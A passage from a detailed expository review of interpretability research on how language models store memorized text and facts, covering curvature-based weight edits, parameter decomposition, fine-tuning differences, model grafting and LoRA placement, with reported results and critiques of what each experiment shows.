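| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature (K-FAC) | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The result on quotations is the most impressive, because the curvature edit suppressed most of them even though neither it nor BalancedSubnet had been tuned on them. Different memorized texts must therefore share something that the edit disturbs.

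Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The edit raised the larger model's perplexity substantially, from 19.0 to 22.8. The unedited OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights scored 23.2 on the same text, so the edit removed about nine tenths of the larger model's advantage over the smaller one. Some of the increase could come from lost memory, since ordinary text contains many names and dates, but perplexity does not measure that part separately.

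Exact recitation is also a strict measure, because a quotation counts only if all eight tokens are correct. If token errors were independent, a score of 16.1% would correspond to getting about 80% of tokens right. They are not independent, because after one wrong token the model continues from its own mistake. Still, part of the collapse comes from requiring several correct tokens in a row, which a test with one-word answers does not require.

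A model that fails to recite a text may still store it. When the researchers shifted the positions of their prompts to expose leftover memories, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

The clearest case is an image classifier with 86 million weights, which Merullo and colleagues trained on photographs. Of these, 10% had random labels that the classifier could learn only by memorizing them. After the edit, the classifier reproduced 3.5% of the wrong labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the correct label for 66.5% of the mislabeled photographs, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 77.2% for a classifier trained without wrong labels. The edit clearly removed memorized labels and spared the skill of recognizing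 objects, but this doesn't show that facts in a language model separate from its skills in the same way.

### From recitation to logic

The researchers then gave the edited language model a range of other tasks.

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text in the prompt (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
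| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Verbatim recitation | 3–16% |

On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, the edit lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model answered from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The edited model could therefore still understand questions and find answers in a text, and most of the loss without the page must have come from something the page could replace.

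However, the edit changed only feed-forward matrices and left every attention weight intact. The experiments with frozen weights showed that finding an answer in the prompt depends heavily on attention, so open-book performance might have suffered much more if the researchers had also removed low-curvature directions from attention matrices. The comparison shows that the removed feed-forward directions matter more for recall than for reading, but it doesn't show that this is true of low-curvature directions in general.

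The edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and the edited model correctly worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, and both wrote the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160. The edited model's only mistake was in the final addition, where it answered 220 instead of the original model's 260. Merullo and colleagues note that some of the edited model's other answers differed more from the original's.

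The edited model kept 95% of its original score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, but this average hides large differences between tasks. Accuracy on logical expressions with "and", "or" and "not" rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, while accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects. The losses were greatest on tasks that required an exact number, even those that people would normally call reasoning.

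The study's results support a spectrum between memorization and reasoning, rather than the separate pathways that some press reports described. The tasks range from one to the other, with arithmetic and factual recall in between, and memorized text activates the high-curvature directions as well as the low-curvature ones. The paper's title and Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* both use the word "spectrum".

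### Memory, or rarely used machinery?

The loss of factual recall was very uneven. The researchers tested 26 relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. The most common relations changed by only a few percentage points, while accuracy for company and chief executive fell by 78% of its original value. (They ordered the relations by a related measure from an earlier OLMo model, so the ranking by frequency is approximate.)

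A country's largest city and a company's chief executive are both stored facts, so if the low-curvature directions held stored facts in general, the edit should have damaged recall of both. The result fits the dilution argument better, because common facts affect the loss on more of the training text and therefore rank higher in curvature. Similarly, the edited model still continued the preamble of the United States Constitution correctly, but could no longer give the next line of the witches' chant from *Macbeth*. These are single examples, but they show that a much-quoted passage can survive the edit even though it is memorized.

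The method can also make the opposite mistake and remove processing that the model rarely needs. Suppose a network uses the rotation matrix and receives (1, 0) in 999 cases out of 1,000 and (0, 1) in the remaining one. If errors in either output matter equally, nearly all the curvature comes from the first input. The edit would then keep the response to (1, 0) and delete the response to (0, 1), which is half of the rotation and not a memory.

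Arithmetic might be a real case of this kind. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized the sums or needs narrow directions for exact calculation. They cite one study describing how language models use trigonometry to add and another describing their arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". Goodfire compares the model to a person who relies on memorized multiplication tables. Such a person recalls 7 × 8 but still has to work out 47 × 68, so a calculation can depend on both memory and procedure.

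The simplest arithmetic test used two-digit numbers, so it cannot show whether the edit removed stored sums or a procedure for adding. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a model with 7 billion weights could easily store every answer. Six-digit numbers would be a better test because they form about 810 billion pairs, too many for the model to store every answer. If the edit did as much damage there, the lost directions could not be a table of complete sums, though they could still hold sums of single digits. In the sheep problem, only the tens digit was wrong, which a lost single-digit sum would explain as well as a failed procedure would.

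Another possibility is that almost any disturbance to these layers would impair recitation and arithmetic. The comparison with SVD gives this some support. The SVD edit used no information about curvature and changed only layer 21, which the curvature edit did not touch, yet it suppressed quotations almost as well, with slightly lower perplexity. In the 1-billion-weight model, however, the curvature edit suppressed more quotations (27.7% survived, against 39.6% with SVD), and it also did better on the image classifier.

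If edits to two different layers have nearly the same effect, they cannot both have deleted the only copy of the memorized text. Either the model needs pieces from several layers to recite a passage, or at least one edit disrupted retrieval of the text. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the small singular directions may coincide with the low-curvature ones, which would explain why the methods agree, but they did not test this directly.

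Merullo and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Pratyusha Sharma, Jordan Ash and Dipendra Misra on LASER, a method that uses SVD truncation on matrices in selected layers to improve reasoning. If removing directions with small singular values can help a model, some of those directions may contain noise rather than anything the model uses. Merullo and colleagues also note that truncation can produce odd text with missing function words.

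BalancedSubnet reduced exact recitation of training passages to 6.0% but lowered accuracy on TriviaQA's factual questions only from 78.0% to 76.6%. Verbatim text and facts may therefore depend on partly different weights, even though the curvature edit damages both.

### How much of the choice was automatic?

The curvature ranking needs no examples of memorized text, but Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to choose the layers and threshold. They tested layers alone and in combinations of up to three, with thresholds from 60% to 90%. Goodfire hopes that future versions can choose these settings from statistics of the data alone.

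Every feed-forward matrix in the model has low-curvature directions, so if low curvature were enough to identify memory, the choice of layer should matter much less than it does. The experiments support the claim that low-curvature directions are important for recitation in some layers, and the researchers found those layers by testing for recitation. Goodfire makes a broader claim, that memorization has "a recognizable signature, independent of where in the model it occurs".

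*CrispEdit* (2026) uses the same low-curvature directions to add new information to a language model without damaging its existing abilities. It uses K-FAC to confine each edit to these directions, where changes should do little harm. The directions are not empty, since removing them stopped OLMo-2 from reciting memorized text, but if they were full of stored facts, new edits would risk overwriting them.

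Both methods could still work as intended. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) describes earlier findings that trained networks typically have a few directions of high curvature and many with curvature close to zero. The near-zero group could include directions that store rarely used memories, directions that support rarely used procedures and directions that do nothing. A new edit could destroy a few rare facts without visibly affecting a general benchmark. An experimenter could check for this by testing a model's knowledge of obscure chief executives before and after the edit. The same study summarizes Merullo and colleagues' result as showing that low-curvature directions encode memorized samples, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

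### Learning the pieces from what each input needs

Curvature-based methods compute directions from an average over the data, and these directions are eigenvectors that must be at right angles to each other. A network that represents many features in superposition has more features than can all be at right angles. Parameter decomposition instead trains a set of weight components to match the parts of the network that each input requires.

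Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They wanted the pieces to add up to the network's original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. They also wanted each piece to be as simple as possible, meaning it spans few directions and few layers.

In their example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue might be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but they would still form a single vector in the space of all the network's weights. Changing the weights along this vector should change the answer to prompts that call for the fact, and removing the vector should make no difference to other prompts. This would give a precise meaning to the claim that a group of weights stores a fact, without requiring the group to be a layer or a type of matrix.

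In practice, the method was expensive, because each piece took up as much memory as the entire network. It also depended heavily on choosing in advance how many pieces each input should use. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. They split each matrix into rank-one pieces and trained small additional networks to predict how much each input needs each piece. This prediction, g, runs from 0 (not needed) to 1 (fully needed). During training, they replaced the matrix with

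W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ,

where each m_c is a random number between g_c and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays in full. A piece with g = 0 can be anywhere between complete and absent, and the network's output should not change. The training objective penalizes any change in the output, any difference between the original matrix and the sum of the pieces, and high values of g.

### What decomposition recovers

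Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on toy networks. In one, a matrix mapped five input features into two dimensions, so the features had to overlap. The method recovered all five columns of the matrix almost exactly. When the researchers inserted an identity matrix, which every input passes through unchanged, the method divided it into two pieces, the minimum for a matrix of that size, rather than one for each feature.

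Another toy network had to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The method found 100 pieces in the matrices that feed the neurons, one for each function. Each piece is needed only when its own input is active, so it is as narrow as a stored fact, but it computes a function over a whole range of numbers. This narrow processing shows that weights can't be classified as memory just because they have few uses.

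The two versions of the method gave different results for the matrix that carries the neurons' output. Braun and colleagues found about 100 separate pieces, one for each function, while the later method found a single block of 50 directions that the network always uses together. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the later answer is right and that the earlier one resulted from a poorly chosen setting, but they were initially unsure what the correct answer was, even for a toy network. The difference matters for separating memory from processing because the earlier result would make the matrix a collection of specialized parts, while the later one would make it shared machinery.

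The largest decomposition so far is of a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divided the model's 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces. About 10,000 of these had any effect, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. Pieces in the attention matrices typically spanned several heads, which supports the idea that a head is not always the right unit of analysis.

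Their method also searches for the combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal does the most damage. To explain why this is needed, they imagine a decomposition with one piece for each training example. Each piece reproduces the model's output on its own example, and a final piece makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition would look like a lookup table even if the model used a general rule, so processing could be mistaken for memory. The search guards against this because the unneeded pieces of a false lookup table would interfere with one another when only some were present.

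So far, the protection is incomplete. The altered model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence after 20 steps of the search, and by 25.3 after 160 steps, so some combinations of "unneeded" pieces clearly matter. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough, but they argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can add up many tiny disturbances from parts that hardly affect normal behaviour.

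The pieces the method selects also do not fully account for the model. Using only those with a predicted importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

The study's detailed examples concern pronouns, closing brackets and emoticons. In the emoticon example, the researchers changed a piece that responds to the eyes, and the model then tended to complete emoticons with a surprised mouth. They chose this example because only a few pieces seemed to handle emoticons. Fine-tuning still gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects. None of the examples isolates a fact such as the colour of the sky. In 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had suggested memorization as a subject for later research.

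In their announcement of the 2026 study (LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026), the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The model they decomposed has about a hundredth as many weights as OLMo-2 7B. They also left out its embedding matrix, which contains about 39 million of the model's 67 million weights, so the analysis didn't cover any facts stored there.

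## How can a fine-tuning change be traced to particular weights?

Curvature and decomposition methods divide up a finished model, in which the effects of all its training are mixed together. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, allows a cleaner test because the experimenter has the weights from before and after the model learned something.

If θ_pre stands for all the weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft for all the weights afterwards, the fine-tuning difference is

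Δ = θ_ft − θ_pre.

Δ is the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the original weights, so adding it to the original weights gives exactly the fine-tuned model. If only the fine-tuned model can name the star of an invented film, Δ must be responsible. Δ also splits exactly into parts for the attention weights, the feed-forward weights and the embeddings. An experimenter can add these parts to the original weights one at a time and see which of them let the model recall the new facts.

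This is a version of the swap test in which the first set of facts is empty. The parts are likely to fit together because both models start from the same weights and fine-tuning usually changes them only a little.

The test has two limits. First, Δ contains everything that changed, including anything the model learned about the style of the new texts, so an experimenter has to separate this from the facts. Second, Δ shows where fine-tuning stored some new facts, but pre-training may have stored the old ones elsewhere, because a model that learns about a new film in fine-tuning can already read names and questions, whereas a model in pre-training learns these skills along with its facts.

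### The size of a change

The effect of changing a weight matrix depends on the inputs the matrix receives, so the simplest approach, assigning the facts to the matrix that changed most, isn't reliable. Suppose a layer only receives multiples of (1, 0). Adding a matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) to its weights has no effect, because the added matrix acts only on the second number of the input, which is always zero. Adding a matrix with rows (0.1, 0) and (0, 0) is a change a hundred times smaller, but it alters the output for every nonzero input.

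The effect of a weight change also depends on later layers, which may respond strongly to one direction of a layer's output and not to another. A group with more weights tends to have a larger total change. Two matrices can also both change a great deal while their product stays the same, as in the earlier example of rescaled value and output matrices.

The size of each weight's change also depends on the training method. AdamW, the optimizer most language-model researchers use, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight that hardly affects the error can move about as far as one that affects it strongly.

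### Grafting

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, introduced a more direct method, which they call model grafting. They copy the fine-tuned values of some weights into the original model:

θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre = θ_pre + γ ⊙ Δ.

The mask γ contains a 1 or a 0 for every weight in the model, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.34, the grafted model has 0.34 where the mask is 1 and 0.30 where it is 0. The grafted model gets no further training.

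The researchers wanted the smallest mask that preserved the fine-tuned model's performance. Most of their experiments used RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it on 13 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. To find a mask for each task, they started with the weights that had changed most, then added or removed weights over about 100 steps of gradient descent to lower the error on the task.

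A mask covering 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500 of them, recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 91.3% on tasks with one input sentence and from 84.3% to 80.9% on tasks with two.

Grafting the same small number of weights worked much less well when they were chosen for having changed the most instead of by the search. This is direct evidence that the size of a weight's change is a poor guide to whether it matters, though it still has some use, because the final masks included many of the most-changed weights.

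The model also needs the weights outside the mask. When Panigrahi and colleagues set them to zero instead of their original values, the model failed even with 90% of its fine-tuned weights in place. The few thousand grafted weights therefore adjust a network that already does most of the computation for judging reviews, and they can't do the task alone.

Wang and Veitch found that optimized edits can succeed in many places, and the search for a mask raises the same problem. There are about 2 to the power of 125,000 ways to choose 8,500 weights out of 85 million, so the choice could contain much information about the task. Starting from the most-changed weights and stopping after 100 steps limits this freedom, but a control would be better. An experimenter could shuffle the entries of Δ, run the same search, and see how well the best mask performs. Even then, a successful graft would show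 only that the chosen weights are sufficient, and other weights might be too.

The result also depended on the optimizer. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent. When the researchers fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, they found small masks that worked well only after adding a penalty on the total movement of the weights. The models had learned the same tasks, so whether a skill ends up in a few thousand weights depends partly on how the model was trained. AdamW's evenly sized steps may spread the useful change over many more weights.

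Most of Δ lay outside the masks, but this part still affected the model's behaviour. The fine-tuned models were overconfident. Their average calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 7.5 percentage points on one-sentence tasks, compared with 2.5 for the grafted models. On a substantially different kind of text from the training data, some grafted models were about 5 points more accurate than the fully fine-tuned ones. Part of a fine-tuning difference may therefore reflect peculiarities of the training data rather than the ability the experimenter wants to locate.

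In another experiment, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once and searched for a separate mask for each. The masks hardly overlapped, except for similar tasks such as those involving two kinds of review. Grafting one task's weights improved that task and a few related ones. The grafts therefore met the specificity criterion fairly well, but they located skills, since none of these tasks requires the model to recall an arbitrary fact.

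### When two groups of weights work together

Grafting whole groups of weights, such as all the attention matrices, avoids the search for a mask. But the results can be hard to divide between the groups. Take an invented example, in which a model answers none of 100 questions about new films before fine-tuning and 90 of them afterwards. The experimenter tests all four combinations:

- With neither change, the model answers 0 questions.
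- With only the attention changes, it answers 10.
- With only the feed-forward changes, it answers 40.
- With both, it answers 90.

Adding the feed-forward changes first raises the score from 0 to 40, a gain of 40. Adding them after the attention changes raises it from 10 to 90, a gain of 80. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the effect of the feed-forward changes without the attention changes, and the second measures their effect when the attention changes are already in place. The attention changes raise the score by 10 if they are added first and by 50 if they are added last.

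The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages each change's contribution over all possible orders. The feed-forward changes receive (40 + 80) / 2 = 60 and the attention changes receive (10 + 50) / 2 = 30. These shares add up to the full 90, while the separate scores of 40 and 10 add up to only 50.

It would be tempting to report that two thirds of the knowledge is in the feed-forward weights. But 40 of the 90 correct answers appear only when both changes are present, and the Shapley value simply gives half of these to each group. Quite different results can lead to the same shares:

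| Attention changes only | Feed-forward changes only | Both | Shapley shares (attention, feed-forward) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 90 | 30, 60 | +40 |
| 30 | 60 | 90 | 30, 60 | 0 |
| 60 | 90 | 90 | 30, 60 | −60 |

The last column is the score with both changes minus the sum of the two separate scores. In the middle row, the groups contribute independently, and one could reasonably say each holds some of the facts. In the bottom row, the feed-forward changes are enough for all 90 answers, and the attention changes duplicate 60 of them.

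The top row is the hardest to interpret. The feed-forward weights may store the missing 40 facts under keys that only the fine-tuned attention weights can deliver. Or each group may hold part of every fact, as in the construction by Nichani, Lee and Bietti, where "Paris" wins because the subject and the relation each add to its score. The claim that one group holds the knowledge requires that group to score close to 90 alone and the other to score close to zero. If the interaction is large, the experimenter can conclude only that the two groups hold or retrieve the facts together.

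Some interactions between changes come from the choice of metric. Suppose each of two changes raises the right answer's score by 2, and the answer needs a gain of 3 to overtake its competitors. Neither change alone produces a correct answer, but together they do. Accuracy then shows a strong interaction even though the two contributions just add. Measuring the right answer's score or rank as well would reveal this.

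The number of hybrids doubles with each added group, so two groups require four tests and ten require 1,024. Llama-3.2-1B has 112 attention and feed-forward matrices, and testing every combination of them would take about 5 × 10³³ hybrids. Researchers therefore have to choose a few combinations that bear on a particular hypothesis.

### Changing weights from token to token

In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (2025), Nief, Richardson and colleagues used grafting to find out how fine-tuned models retrieve new facts. They presented a revised version, *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

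An ordinary graft uses the same hybrid for the whole text. Nief and colleagues switch weights while the model is reading. For each component c, such as one matrix, and each token position t, their mask γ_c(t) determines whether the model uses the fine-tuned weights or the original ones:

θ_c(t) = θ_c^ft if γ_c(t) = 1, and θ_c^pre if γ_c(t) = 0.

This is possible because a language model can process a text one token at a time. It saves each position's attention keys and values, and later positions read them. To graft only at the last token of "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", the procedure is as follows:

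1. Process everything up to "movie" with the original weights, and save the keys and values.
2. Switch the chosen components to their fine-tuned weights and process "with". This token can still read the saved keys and values.
3. Check whether the model now gives a high probability to the right co-star.

A graft leaves the residual stream as it is and changes only what the next component adds to it, whereas activation patching can overwrite what earlier layers have written there. If the stream at that point is x, the grafted component adds f_ft(x) instead of f_pre(x). Any new information therefore has to come from the fine-tuned weights or from how they transform the information already in the stream.

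The experiments used four models: Llama-3.2-1B, Pythia 2.8B, GPT-2 XL and an instruction-tuned version of Gemma with about 2 billion weights. The researchers generated details of 1,000 films, each with two actors, a title, a main character, a genre, a year, a city and box-office earnings. In the main dataset, the titles were invented and the actors were real people paired at random. The researchers used ten templates to turn these details into just under 10,000 training texts. Five templates produced texts that resembled short articles, and the other five produced questions and answers or single sentences.

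The random pairing makes this a test of stored facts, unlike the classification tasks that Panigrahi and colleagues used.

Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the model's five most probable next tokens. They did this to allow for cases where the model was about to give the film's title first, or split its probability between "Rob" and "Robert". But the measure is lenient. In one example, Gemma would have answered "John", which had a probability of 90%, but the answer counted as correct because "Uta", the start of the right name, came fifth with 0.8%. Such an unusual name could hardly have come fifth by chance, so the model did retrieve something about the pair.

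### Two routes to the answer

In the first set of experiments, the researchers grafted all the fine-tuned weights at some positions and none at the others. "Name" in the table means the tokens of the actor's name in the prompt.

| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Share of co-stars in the top five |
|---|---|
| Name and last token | Full or nearly full recovery in all four models |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma, and much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
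| Name only | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| All except the last token | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |
| All except the name and the last token | Near zero in all four models |

The fully fine-tuned Gemma scored 100%.

Nief and colleagues infer two routes to the answer. In one, the enrichment route, the fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star while the model processes the name. The original weights can then extract the answer at the last token, although the original model never trained on these films. This resembles the account of Geva, Bastings and colleagues, in which early layers enrich the subject and later attention extracts the attribute.

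In the recall route, the original weights process the name, so the name's vector contains nothing about the new film. With the fine-tuned weights at the last token, the model still names the co-star in some cases. Those weights must therefore store information about which actors belong together, not just extract it from the name's vector.

In Gemma, the positions interact strongly. Using the fine-tuned weights at the last token raises the score from about 0 to 53 if all other positions have the original weights, but from about 0 to 100 if they have the fine-tuned ones. The Shapley calculation would give the last token roughly three quarters of the credit and the other positions one quarter, but nearly half of the correct answers depend on fine-tuned weights in both places.

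The last word of the test prompt, "with", is also part of the phrase that expresses the relation. To check whether this mattered, the researchers tried a second prompt ending in "A: An actor named". The results were similar, so the model seems to recall the co-star wherever it has to produce the name. They also tried adding the film's title to the prompt. Grafting at the title alone was not enough to recover the co-star, but in all four models, grafting at both the title and the last token worked better than grafting at the last token alone.

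These experiments show where in the text the model needs its new weights, but not which of those weights it needs there. The model applies the same matrices at the name and at the last token, so one feed-forward layer could supply the fact by both routes. To identify the weights, the researchers had to divide the graft by component.

The position grafts also include the fine-tuned embeddings of the tokens at those positions, so some of the information in the enrichment route could come from the embeddings of the actor's name. Embeddings cannot explain the recall route, because the embedding of "with" is the same for all 1,000 films.

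### Separating the format from the facts

Fine-tuning on these texts teaches a model which actors co-starred, how the texts are structured, and that "starred in a movie with" should be followed by an actor's name. If an experimenter grafted only the feed-forward weights and the model failed, the attention weights might hold the missing facts, or they might only encode which parts of such a text to attend to.

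Nief and colleagues trained two fine-tuned models. One learned the format of the task but not the facts in the test, and the other learned both. When they moved weights from the second model into the first, any improvement had to come from the facts, since both models had already learned the format.

The first comparison used the reversal curse, a known weakness of language models. A model trained only on texts in which Tom Cruise comes before Josh Hartnett can learn to name Hartnett when the prompt mentions Cruise, but it generally fails to name Cruise when the prompt mentions Hartnett. The format-only model was trained on texts with the actors always in one order, and the other model was trained on both orders. The test used the order that the format-only model had never seen.

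The researchers then grafted components at the last token, with these results for Gemma and Llama:

- Grafting the attention output matrices and the feed-forward layers worked nearly as well as grafting all the attention and feed-forward weights. The query, key and value matrices could come from the format-only model with little loss.
- Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the network, which is about four layers in each model.
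- Leaving out the output matrices and grafting only the feed-forward layers lowered top-five accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.
- Each half of the feed-forward layer, the part that expands the vector and the part that contracts it again, recovered some performance when combined with the output matrices. Good performance required both.

This control removes most of the ambiguity about format, but the format-only model had still learned every pair of actors in the other order. The grafted weights may have added the reversed facts from scratch or made the existing facts usable in the other direction.

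A second experiment avoids this problem. Here the format-only model trained on different actors and different films from those in the test. The researchers combined three models in one hybrid:

1. The original model supplied all the weights that the experiment did not replace.
2. The format-only model supplied the query, key and value matrices at the last token, in the second half of the layers. It also supplied selected components at the actor's name, in all layers.
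3. The model that had learned the facts supplied only the output matrices and feed-forward layers at the last token, again in the second half of the layers.

The hybrid reached a top-five accuracy of 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama when it used the format-only model's query, key and value matrices to process the name. Also using the format-only model's output matrices at the name improved the results further. Using its feed-forward layers there instead gave about the same performance as grafting only at the last token.

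None of the attention or feed-forward weights that processed the name in this hybrid had been trained on the facts, so the co-stars must have come from the output matrices and feed-forward layers in the second half of the network. This meets the sufficiency criterion for a good share of the facts in Gemma and about a third in Llama. It is also more specific than the evidence from editing, because these weights came from fine-tuning rather than a search for values that would give the right answer.

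The division puts the attention output matrix with the feed-forward layers, and the value matrix with the query and key matrices. It therefore matches neither the split between attention and feed-forward layers nor the split between QK and OV. Grafting all four attention matrices as a single block would not have revealed this.

The output matrix's contribution is less clear. Nief and colleagues suggest that it learns operations that trigger the right recall in the later feed-forward layers, in which case it would mainly supply better keys. But the format-only model's output matrix was a poor substitute, so the part that matters must be specific to the facts, or at least to the feed-forward weights trained alongside it. The matrix could store part of each association itself.

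A third possibility is that the two models' weights fit together poorly because the models were trained separately. The control hybrid described earlier, built from two models that know the same facts, would show how much of the loss comes from this poor fit.

The losses of 29% and 41% measure what the output matrix adds when the feed-forward changes are already in place, so they should also not be taken as its share of the knowledge. As in the invented example, it could add far less if it were added before them.

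### Why ablation gave a different picture

Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that blocking attention at the last position harmed recall more than blocking the feed-forward layers there. But in the grafting experiments, most of the attention weights at the last position did not need to learn the facts. Nief and colleagues say the results differ because grafting does not delete any computation.

The two results are compatible. Blocking attention is bound to be harmful, because if the actor's name cannot reach the last position, no feed-forward layer there can determine whose co-star to recall. A graft replaces attention trained on the facts with attention trained only on the format, which can still carry the name to that position. Together, the results show that the model needs attention at that point but that general attention is enough.

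The two studies also tested facts that the models had learned in different ways. Geva, Bastings and colleagues tested associations from pre-training, such as the owner of Beats Music, which may have appeared in many contexts. Nief and colleagues tested facts learned in ten passes through a set of short templates. A model trained quickly on 1,000 arbitrary pairs may store them close to its output, where the training signal is most direct. This would be consistent with the proposal by Dai, Rao and colleagues that fine-tuning leaves new facts out of the middle layers.

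### Real films and other models

Templates are much more uniform than ordinary text, so Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model. A language model wrote five rephrased versions of each article. Grafting at the name and the last token again recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance, and grafting everywhere else left the model no better than the original. Each route alone was weaker than with the invented films, and the researchers reported top-50 accuracy alongside top-five accuracy to make the effects visible.

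The pattern is encouraging, but 20 films are a small sample. Details of some films may also have been public before release and already in the model's earlier training data. The test concerned positions, so it does not show whether the output matrices and late feed-forward layers play the same role for real articles.

Two other synthetic datasets gave results similar to the main results. One used invented actors as well as invented films. The other assigned real actors to the wrong real films, so fine-tuning had to overwrite some facts the model might already have known. Whether a name was familiar seems to have made little difference.

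The type of model made a much larger difference. The recall route was strong in Gemma and Llama but weak in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, so the component experiments concentrate on Gemma and Llama. GPT-2 XL had the strongest enrichment route, possibly because its 48 layers allow more processing of the name before the last token draws on it. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia, grafting at every position except the name worked far better than grafting at the last token alone. Nief and colleagues suspect that these models also retrieve the fact at positions between the name and the last token, such as "movie", and then pass it to the last token.

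They suggest that newer models have more expressive attention, which can extract a fact even from a name that hasn't been enriched. But unlike the two older models, Gemma and Llama also have gated feed-forward layers and share keys and values among query heads, and their normalization and training data differ too. Four models are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

The strength of each route also depended on how intensively the researchers trained the models. Their standard fine-tuning made the models forget some of what they knew. When the researchers used a learning rate ten times lower and mixed ordinary web text and film reviews into the training data, the overall pattern remained, but each route alone recovered fewer co-stars. The 53% figure for Gemma's recall route is therefore partly due to intensive fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts.

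Grafting can also underestimate what a group of weights holds. Hybrids sometimes gave most of their probability to common tokens such as "the", which Nief and colleagues attribute to a mixture of features that makes the model's prediction uncertain. A fact could then be present in the grafted weights without appearing among the top five predictions. Nief and colleagues tested only a few of the possible grafts. They also did not divide the enrichment route by component, so the weights that add a co-star to an actor's name could be feed-forward weights, attention weights or embeddings.

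## Do new facts and new skills change different weights?

Grafting traced some newly learned facts about films to the attention output matrices and the late feed-forward layers. Training on a new skill might change the same weights, so this result doesn't show that they specialize in memory. If facts and skills depend on different weights, the effects of fine-tuning on facts should lie in different places from the effects of fine-tuning on skills. Some researchers have tested this by training only certain matrices, and others by training the whole model and then examining the changes.

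### Choosing where a model may learn

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix W and adds a small trained correction. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* writes the result as

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed scale. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r is the rank. At rank 16, B and A together have 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. The product BA is a sum of r outer products, so the adapter (the pair B and A) adds at most r key-value pairs to the matrix.

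The experimenter chooses which matrices get an adapter and freezes everything else, so whatever the model learns must be in the adapters. Comparing placements therefore shows which kinds of matrix can learn a task, provided the groups of weights being compared are similar in size. The Pythia experiment on memorized passages did not meet this condition, but one by Thinking Machines, an AI company, did. In Llama-3.1-8B, its rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices have 0.25 billion weights, and its rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward matrices have 0.24 billion.

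The attention adapters still did clearly worse than the feed-forward ones, and using both was no better than using feed-forward adapters alone. The researchers tried many learning rates for each placement, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the gap. Feed-forward adapters also did better in a mixture-of-experts model, on written-out reasoning, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

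These experiments taught models to follow instructions and reason, not to recall arbitrary facts. If feed-forward layers only stored facts and attention did the processing, the attention adapters should have done better. So even if new facts prove easier to learn in feed-forward layers, this would not show that the layers specialize in facts, because they seem easier to train for other purposes too.

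### Learning one skill without losing others

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, trained selected matrices in models that answer questions about images. They taught each model five skills in turn: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text and telling the time from a clock. Eight other benchmarks measured what the model lost. For a model called LLaVA-OneVision, the average results over three orders of training were as follows, in percentage points:

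| Weights trained | Gain on the skill being taught | Change on the other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| All attention matrices | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Query, key and value matrices | +14.9 | +0.2 |
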